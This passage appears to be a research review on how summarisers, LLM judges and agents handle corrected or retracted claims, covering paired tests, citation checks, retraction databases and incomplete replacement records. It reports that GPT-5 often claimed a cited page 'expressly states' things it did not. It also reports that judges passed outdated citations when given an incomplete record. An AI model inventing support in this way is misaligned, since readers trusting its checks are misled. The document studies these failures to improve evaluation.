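GPT-5 was the only judge that detected viewpoint distortion well. The other three were close to guessing on whole summaries, though they did better on single sentences (Claude scored 76% and GPT-5 87%). False alarms may explain why they did worse on whole summaries. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of good sentences and fails any summary with a flagged sentence, it will fail 34% of faultless four-sentence summaries (1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>). Sending single sentences back for correction may therefore be better than rejecting whole summaries.

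None of the ten categories covers a claim that a speaker later takes back. If a summary kept the claim but left out the turn that withdrew it, the annotators could mark a missed turn, the same label they would give a harmless omission.

### A test with paired documents

A direct test of status errors would use documents that are identical except for the status or holder of one claim. It could work like this:

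1. Start with a document in which the author states a claim, such as the March report with its 40 million euros.
2. Make a second version with a correction to that claim, and a third that attributes the claim to somebody else ("A consultancy put the cost at 40 million euros").
3. Add a correction of similar length about something else, such as the date of the outage, to the versions without the real one. A summariser then can't do well just by reacting to the word "correction".
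4. Ask for the same kind of summary of every version, and score the claim for content, holder and status.
5. Count false alarms, meaning summaries of the original version that call the claim withdrawn or doubtful, or credit it to somebody else.

AuthMem-Bench uses similar pairs to test agents' memories. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) uses them to test judges that check whether an answer cites a replaced document. Each wrong answer has a matching one that cites the same document on an earlier date, when it was still current. A further control cites a document that a newer one has amended but not replaced. Shah and colleagues count an error as caught only if the judge gives the right reason, because a judge may reject an answer over something unrelated. By the same rule, a summary that calls the 40 million "disputed" should get no credit for reporting the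 withdrawal.

Here are invented results for two summarisers and 100 documents, each in three versions. The prompt asks for the cost of the outage, so every summary gives one. A summary with several errors is counted only in the first column that applies.

| Summariser | Version of the document | Wrong content | Wrong holder | Wrong status | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | 3 | 1 | 2 | 94 |
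| A | Claim corrected | 4 | 0 | 26 | 70 |
| A | Claim attributed to a consultancy | 3 | 22 | 0 | 75 |
| B | Original | 3 | 10 | 25 | 62 |
| B | Claim corrected | 3 | 0 | 5 | 92 |
| B | Claim attributed to a consultancy | 3 | 7 | 0 | 90 |

Summariser B scores much better on the altered documents and slightly better on average (81% correct against 80%), but it also casts doubt on figures that nobody has corrected. If 5% of a company's reports contain a corrected figure and the rest are like the original, A gets about 93% of summaries right (0.95 × 94 + 0.05 × 70) and B about 64%. Without the original version in the test, this company would have chosen the wrong summariser.

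Asking for the cost in the prompt makes the results easier to compare, but it also draws attention to the claim. A second run that asks only for a summary would show how often each summariser leaves the claim out.

The same documents can test a checker. It should accept the summary "The outage cost 40 million euros" when given the original version and reject it when given the corrected one. The formula from *SummaC* scores the summary the same against both versions, or higher against the corrected one, so the formula would fail this test on every pair.

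Using a language model to score the results is risky. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that a small judge model sometimes marked an answer as correct even though it contained the outdated value. A program that searches for "40 million" would find the old figure every time, but it would also flag a correct summary that says "not the 40 million first reported". A sensible compromise is to have the program find the summaries with the old figure and a person read them.

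Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no benchmark that plants corrections in otherwise identical documents and scores the summaries, although one may have appeared elsewhere. StreamSum comes closest because it uses timelines of changing news stories. Zou and colleagues supplemented AlignScore with a small human check for outdated claims, but their main results are still average scores for support. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tests answers to questions about documents that change over time. In one task, the model receives deliberately wrong context, and the graders record whether its answer points out the conflict, but this doesn't count towards its score.

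Turning StreamSum into a paired test would probably take little work. Each timeline would need a second version that replaces the update overturning a claim with an update about something else, and scorers would need to assess that claim instead of the whole summary.

### Checks that a reader or an agent can make

Someone who doubts a claim in a summary can ask the model for the passage that supports the claim and any later passage that changes it, but they need to check both answers against the source.

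In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested the first request on legal citations. Fourteen model configurations received a paragraph from a court opinion or legal brief and the text it cited, then judged whether that text supported the paragraph's claim. They caught at least 93% of citations that Verma had switched to an unrelated case. When Verma changed only the page number, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The wrong page usually came from the same dispute, and the models seem to have accepted a passage on the right topic as support.

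In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, it claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there. One such page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City, and GPT-5 credited it with a sentence about judging statements in context. (Some of the changed pages may have supported the claim by chance, since legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels in only 84% to 88% of cases.)

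A reader should therefore ask for the exact words and search for them in the source. Software can do this automatically. The system in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) rejects any quotation that does not match the document character for character and asks the model to try again. Checking matters because people trust answers with an explanation more than answers without one, even when the explanation is wrong, according to earlier research cited in *Think Before You Attribute* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2025).

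Models given stricter instructions catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Verma told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. On court opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 78% of the wrong pages instead of 59%, but it wrongly rejected 36% of the valid citations instead of 12%. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 52% of the wrong pages instead of 37%, and its false alarms rose only from 4% to 5%.

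Which model is more useful depends on how common errors are. Suppose 5 of 100 citations point to the wrong page. With the strict prompt, Gemini would catch about four of them and wrongly flag about 35 valid citations. Claude would catch two or three and wrongly flag about five. A person who has to look up every flagged citation may prefer Claude, while a lawyer about to file a brief may accept the extra work with Gemini to catch more errors.

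A claim may have been corrected even when the quotation supporting it is genuine, and a checker that reads only the supporting passage will miss a correction elsewhere. *AtomCite* (2026) describes a system that checks page citations and then searches nearby pages for a better one to cite. Its accuracy at judging citations stayed at 91.9% whether it searched one page or five on either side. This is because its verdict depends only on the cited page, so a correction on the next page would not have changed it.

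Batista and colleagues built a classifier that predicts whether a sentence needs no quotation, one or several. It uses features such as the sentence's length and the number of names in it, and does not use the source. "The outage cost 40 million euros" is short and simple, so the classifier would probably predict one quotation. But the sentence needs two: the March sentence and the note that withdraws it.

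The text around a quotation can show who holds the claim and whether the author accepts it. B and colleagues asked analysts to judge whether a source sentence supported a summary, and showed them the sentences before and after it. In another version, they showed analysts three possible supporting sentences, which seemed to work better, perhaps because a summary often combines several source sentences. For the consultancy's forecast, the surrounding sentences may well be more useful, because one of them may contain the author's rejection of it.

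The second request, for a later passage that changes the claim, has less evidence behind it. *Jarvis* (2026), a voice assistant for group conversations, has a prompt that could serve as a model. The assistant receives a list of mistakes people have made while discussing a document and has to identify which ones someone has since corrected. A mistake counts as corrected only if someone has stated the correct fact, so returning to the topic or admitting to not remembering is not enough. The assistant also has to cite the sentence in the document that contains the correct fact, if it can.

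For written sources, the question could be "Does any later passage correct, withdraw or question this claim? Quote the passage and give the current figure, if there is one." The phrase "if there is one" allows for a figure that the author has withdrawn without replacing. A precise question like this is probably better than asking the model to reconsider, since Park and colleagues found that such general instructions helped only a little.

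The search also needs limits, because revision checks led to repeated searches in *OfficeQA Pro*. For the outage, an agent could search everything the author published after March for the figure, the word "outage" and any reference to section 3. It needs the section number because a retraction such as "We withdraw the figure in section 3 of our report" contains neither the figure itself nor the word "outage".

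The results for three possible claims would look like this:

| Claim in the summary | Passage that supports it | Passage that changes it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outage cost 40 million euros. | The sentence in the March report | The April note | Give 14 million, and mention the old figure if people still use it |
| Outages will cost 90 million euros next year. | The consultancy's forecast, as quoted in the report | The author's reasons for rejecting it | Name the consultancy and say that the author does not accept the forecast |
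| The outage cost 55 million euros. | None | None | Remove the claim |

If the agent finds no later passage, it should record which documents it searched and when, and not simply mark the claim as current.

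## Checking a source against records of retraction and replacement

A summary can match its source perfectly and still mislead, because the publisher may have withdrawn the source. If the company had retracted the whole March report and an agent had only an old copy, comparing the summary with the report would not reveal the retraction. The agent has to look outside the document, ideally in a record of which documents publishers have retracted or replaced.

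### How the lookup works

Ordinary software can do the lookup:

1. Find the document's identifier, such as the DOI (a permanent code) of a scientific paper.
2. Query a record that lists changes of status under that identifier.
3. Drop the document, flag it or replace it with the current version.

A model's memory is a poor substitute for the query, since the models that Thelwall tested missed more than 80% of retractions.

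| Document | Identifier | Record | What it contains | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific paper | DOI | Retraction Watch data, through Crossref | Type of notice, date and reasons | Some entries have no DOI |
| Scientific paper | DOI | OpenAlex | A yes/no flag for retraction | The flag does not cover corrections or expressions of concern |
| Internet standard | RFC number | RFC index and list of errata | Later standards that replace or update it, and verified errors | An update changes part of a standard but leaves it in force |
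| EU law | CELEX number | EUR-Lex | Corrigenda, consolidated versions and whether the act is in force | The original publication keeps its errors |
| Company report | Often none | Whatever the company keeps | Varies | There may be no record at all |

Gracia suggests that builders of training data could drop, replace or flag faulty texts if each text carried a pointer to its correction. An agent has the same options. If a journal has retracted a paper without a replacement, the agent can drop it or keep it with a warning. For an EU law, it can usually switch to the consolidated version, which includes the corrections. It should replace an old Internet standard with the new one, unless the question is about a date when the old one still applied. After replacing any source, the agent needs to write a new summary from the new document.

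Even the results of a simple query can be misread. In an example from Crossref, which registers DOIs, a query for one retraction notice returns the retraction twice, once from the publisher and once from Retraction Watch. The publisher's entry contains the DOI of the retracted paper, but the Retraction Watch entry contains the DOI of the notice itself, which may be an error in the example. Software that treated both DOIs as retracted papers would mark the notice as retracted too.

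### What the records miss

Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions, launched its database in 2015, and Crossref bought it in September 2023. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch*, the site's staff update the database every working day and have found many retractions that publishers never reported to Crossref. They also record some corrections and expressions of concern, but less completely. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) notes that the database may still have records of articles that one publisher, the ACM, has moved to an archive closed to the public.

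The site's co-founder, Ivan Oransky, avoids calling the database comprehensive. He told MIT Technology Review that somebody has to do all the work by hand for the records to be accurate, and that nobody has the resources to cover everything.

The Scientist's *Rising Retraction Rates* reports that the Retraction Watch database contains more than 64,000 articles, while RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* gives a total of more than 130,000 publications for its own collection. RetractBASE also counts withdrawn publications and combines several databases, so the difference does not measure how many retractions Retraction Watch has missed.

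*Reassessment of the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (2024) reports on 49,924 DOIs that at least one of Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science listed as retracted in April 2023. The sources disagreed about more than one in five of them. Sebo and Sebo cite a lower level of agreement from the same research, with all four sources consistently listing only 3% of retracted publications. The two figures probably differ in how they count papers that a database does not cover. Both predate Crossref's purchase of the Retraction Watch data, so agreement may have improved since.

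A later comparison of 11 databases and 85,392 items considered only the publications that each database covered. Its abstract, reproduced by Price (2024) in *Research Article*, suggests that people keep citing retracted papers partly because authors and publishers struggle to identify them systematically.

*Scholarly Record Ontology*, a page by the consultancy Tesseract Academy, reports 1,798 papers that are marked as retracted in Retraction Watch but not in Crossref's metadata, and 20,458 that are marked in Crossref's metadata but not in Retraction Watch. These counts suggest that Crossref's list is longer, but Crossref has described the Retraction Watch list as longer. The lists may have changed, or the consultancy may have counted differently. Either way, an agent that finds no retraction in one list has reason to check another.

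Records can also wrongly list works as retracted. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, added Retraction Watch data in December 2023 and marked about 2,300 works as retracted when they had only received corrections or expressions of concern. Portenoy (2024), in *Retractions data update*, announced the fix in March 2024 and warned that two downloadable copies of the catalogue still contained the errors. Anyone still using one of those copies will find no sign in it that OpenAlex has corrected them.

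The Retraction Watch database distinguishes between retractions, corrections, expressions of concern and reinstatements, where a journal restores a paper. Software that uses a yes/no field to record whether a paper appears in the database would treat all four as retractions. It should read the type of notice and, if a paper has several notices, their dates.

OpenAlex seems to have become much more reliable. In October 2026, Gracia looked up 397 retracted papers and found that OpenAlex flagged 392 of them. But Gracia had drawn the sample from Retraction Watch, which also supplies data to OpenAlex. The result shows that Retraction Watch's data now reach OpenAlex, but not how many retractions both have missed.

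### What a retraction notice should contain

Lookups depend on publishers announcing retractions in a form that software can read. In its 2024 recommended practice, NISO asks them to put "RETRACTED:" before the paper's title. Without the colon, a title such as "Retracted Teeth" could confuse people and software. The PDF should have a watermark and the date of retraction. The paper and the retraction notice should link to each other, and the notice should be free to read. NISO also asks publishers to send machine-readable notifications to the databases that received the original paper.

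A lookup can fail because some publishers give the notice and the paper the same DOI, and some delete the paper's record instead of updating it.

NISO lists eight essential pieces of metadata for a retracted paper and eight for its notice, but it only recommends giving the reason for the retraction. A publisher can therefore supply every essential item and still leave a summariser unable to tell whether the findings are wrong or the paper is a duplicate. COPE's guidelines already asked for the reason in 2019, so a notice that states only that a paper has been retracted does not meet them. Publishers cannot always comply, because they may need an institution's consent to mention its findings of misconduct. NISO warns that people and software may wrongly take a missing label as evidence that the concern it would indicate does not exist.

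A lookup may also find nothing wrong with a paper because its retraction notice has not been published yet. COPE's 2025 guidelines call for retraction notices as soon as possible but set no deadline. Andrew Grey, a researcher who has identified many problematic papers, told Retraction Watch that publication can take many months after the decision to retract. COPE recommends an expression of concern when resolving a credible problem will take several months, but lookups may miss these too, because the Retraction Watch data cover them less completely than retractions.

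NISO's recommendations are voluntary and don't cover ordinary corrections, although some of the metadata could be used for them. The recommendations therefore set no standard for a document like the April note, which corrects one figure in a report and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Judges that trust an incomplete record

Shah and colleagues tested how gaps in a record affect an LLM judge. They took 48 cases from the RFC index in which one Internet standard had replaced another. Each case paired a question about which document specified a particular subject on a given date with an answer that wrongly cited the old standard after its replacement had appeared. For each case, they also wrote a correct answer citing the new standard, in addition to the matched correct answers described in the previous section.

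The judges read the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. The researchers removed sentences that mentioned the replacement, so the judges usually had to infer it. For example, RFC 6312 and RFC 6342 have the same title and almost identical abstracts, and appeared a month apart in 2011.

When the judges also received the correct entry from the index, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all 48 errors and Gemma 4 26B caught 47. A plain lookup in the same index also catches all 48, so this result is weak evidence of the judges' ability.

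The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of these errors each judge caught.

| What the judge received | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both texts and no record | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Texts and the entry "in force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Texts and the entry "no replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
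| Texts and "in force", labelled an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| Texts and "in force", with a warning that the record is incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Of the 77 errors they missed when the entry read "in force", they passed 75 without comment. The same happened with a second random selection of removed entries, which shared 12 with the first. Gemini fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5 from 24 to 10, Claude from 19 to 12 and Gemma from 17 to 0.

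All four judges did much worse with the entry "no replacement recorded" than with the texts alone, even though the entry was true. A developer therefore cannot solve the problem just by describing the gap in the record more carefully.

Shah and colleagues could not establish why the judges deferred to the record. Trusting it was reasonable, since nothing in the ordinary prompt suggested it had gaps. The entry was also short and explicit, while the judges had to infer the replacement from two abstracts. In a later exploratory run, the researchers let the judges report a conflict between the record and the texts. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, so it had often detected the conflict but had no way to report it. Gemma reported three conflicts, GPT-5.5 two and Claude none.

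### Why a warning is not a complete fix

With the warning, every judge except Gemma recovered most of the catches it had lost, although Claude's improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. False alarms also returned. The table shows how many of the 48 correct answers citing a standard that had been updated but not replaced each judge wrongly called out of date.

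| What the judge received | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both texts and no record | 6 | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Texts and the incomplete record | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The same, labelled an unverified note | 4 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| The same, with a warning | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The record was right about all 48 of these standards. A judge that weighed it against the texts case by case would have had no reason to flag more of them after the warning. The judges seem instead to have gone back to relying on the texts. (Some false alarms are debatable. All four judges flagged an older standard after an update had introduced a new version of its protocol, and a reader might well prefer the newer document.)

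The results also give a rough idea of how complete a record must be before showing it to a judge pays off. Suppose it contains a share c of all replacements, and the judge catches all of those plus a share g of the ones that are missing:

total caught = c + (1 − c) × g

GPT-5.5 caught 9 of the 24 errors missing from the record, so g is 0.375. From the texts alone it caught 46 of the 48 errors, or 96%. It would match that rate using the record only if the record contained about 93% of replacements. The same calculation gives 89% for Gemini, 65% for Gemma and 63% for Claude. These estimates are based on few cases and ignore the benefit of fewer false alarms.

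Keeping the record away from the judge may work better. Software would look up every citation first, and where it found no replacement, the judge would check the citation from the texts alone. With half the entries missing, the lookup catches 24 errors. Adding the errors that each judge catches from the texts alone brings the total to 47 for Gemini and GPT-5.5, 41 for Claude and 37 for Gemma. With the warning, the totals were 46 for Gemini, 47 for GPT-5.5, 41 for Claude and 29 for Gemma. Shah and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and it would keep the false alarms the judges raise from the texts alone.

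It also depends on the judge having both documents, which retrieval may not provide, and on the two being similar. When the old and new standards had nearly identical titles, the judges caught 29 to 33 of 33 replacements from the texts alone. When the titles differed, they caught 2 to 13 of 15. A new standard often repeats much of the old one's abstract, but the April note hardly resembles the March report.

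The test covers only one collection, and the three commercial judges now have successors. The researchers removed entries at random, but the entries missing from a real record may be mostly recent changes or changes from a particular publisher.

Their attempt to build a record from scratch went less well. An AI system extracted 186 links between old and new clauses from 111 Indian documents on rooftop solar power. Two of the researchers checked 34 of the links and found that five involved no change. The answer key for that test also failed its quality checks, so the researchers treat the results as descriptive only. A company that had a model compile its list of withdrawn figures would need to check for false entries as well as missing ones.

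### A score for retracted citations

A source can be in good standing and still rely on retracted work. Of the 397 retracted papers that Gracia found in OpenAlex, 212 (53%) had received at least one citation a year or more after the retraction. Gracia also had an AI model, Claude, check 32 citations, and it confirmed 24. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. The check failed its planned quality control, so these are examples and not an estimate of how often this happens.

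Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a score for AI systems that write about research:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) ÷ (all citations that support a claim)

Neutral discussion of a retraction does not count against the system. If an answer has no supporting citations, the formula divides by one.

Suppose a review has 40 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers that it doesn't flag as retracted. Its score is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. This is worse than it looks, because Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the literature may often score about 0.998, since retractions are rare. The review cites retracted papers at about 25 times the rate implied by that estimate (5% against 0.2%).

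The score also treats all citations alike. If the review's main conclusion rests on the two retracted papers, the other 38 citations don't support it. Adding 60 sound citations on minor points would raise the score to 0.98 without changing the conclusion, and an answer with no citations would score 1. Gaps in the records also raise the score. If the lookup finds only one of the two retractions, the review scores 0.975.

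Chauhan acknowledges that the score is imperfect and expects it to be most useful for disputed topics or fields with a lot of fraud, where retracted papers are concentrated. Anyone who uses it should also list the retracted papers and the claims that depend on them, because an editor can't tell what to fix from a score of 0.95.

### Records that name what they replace

Several projects propose storing the link between old and new versions in the documents themselves. Pratt (2026), in *Symposium*, describes a shared archive for AI research agents in which nobody can alter a published item. An agent corrects or withdraws an item by publishing a new one that names the old one in a "supersedes" field. The agent must also explain the change in a "supersedes_rationale" field. Software can check that the explanation exists, but not the quality of the explanation.

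Since the old item never changes, it cannot point to its replacement. An agent that opens the old item directly has to search the archive for later items that mention it, or the agent will miss the correction as a reader of an old PDF would.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting each record in a public database of AI test results link to the record it replaced and the one that replaced it. A retracted record would carry a flag and a short reason. The procedure has not yet been used in a dispute.

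A link to a newer version does not show whether an old citation still holds, so *Evidence Records for Public-Record Changes* (2026) records the direction of each correction. One of its corrections added three records and withdrew none, so the old collection had been incomplete but earlier citations still stood. A more serious problem was that nine of 13 records in one category reported a change that had not happened.

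Some evidence suggests that supplying a claim's status helps. Shah and colleagues' judges did well when given a correct record, larger models in Gracia's test used labels to pick the corrected text, and Consensus cited fewer retracted papers after adding retraction data. There is much less evidence for the new fields. Pratt has built a working version of the archive but has not tested whether it reduces errors, and Chauhan's score is also untested as a remedy.

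For the outage, the company could combine these ideas in a short entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old claim | The outage cost 40 million euros (March report, section 3) |
| Status | Withdrawn in April |
| Replacement | 14 million euros (April note) |
| Reason | The old figure included 26 million euros already booked against an earlier outage |
| Effect on the rest of the report | None directly; check any conclusions that used the old figure |

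An agent that found this entry could correct the figure and keep the rest of the report. With only a yes/no flag on the whole document, it would have to either discard sound material or ignore the correction.
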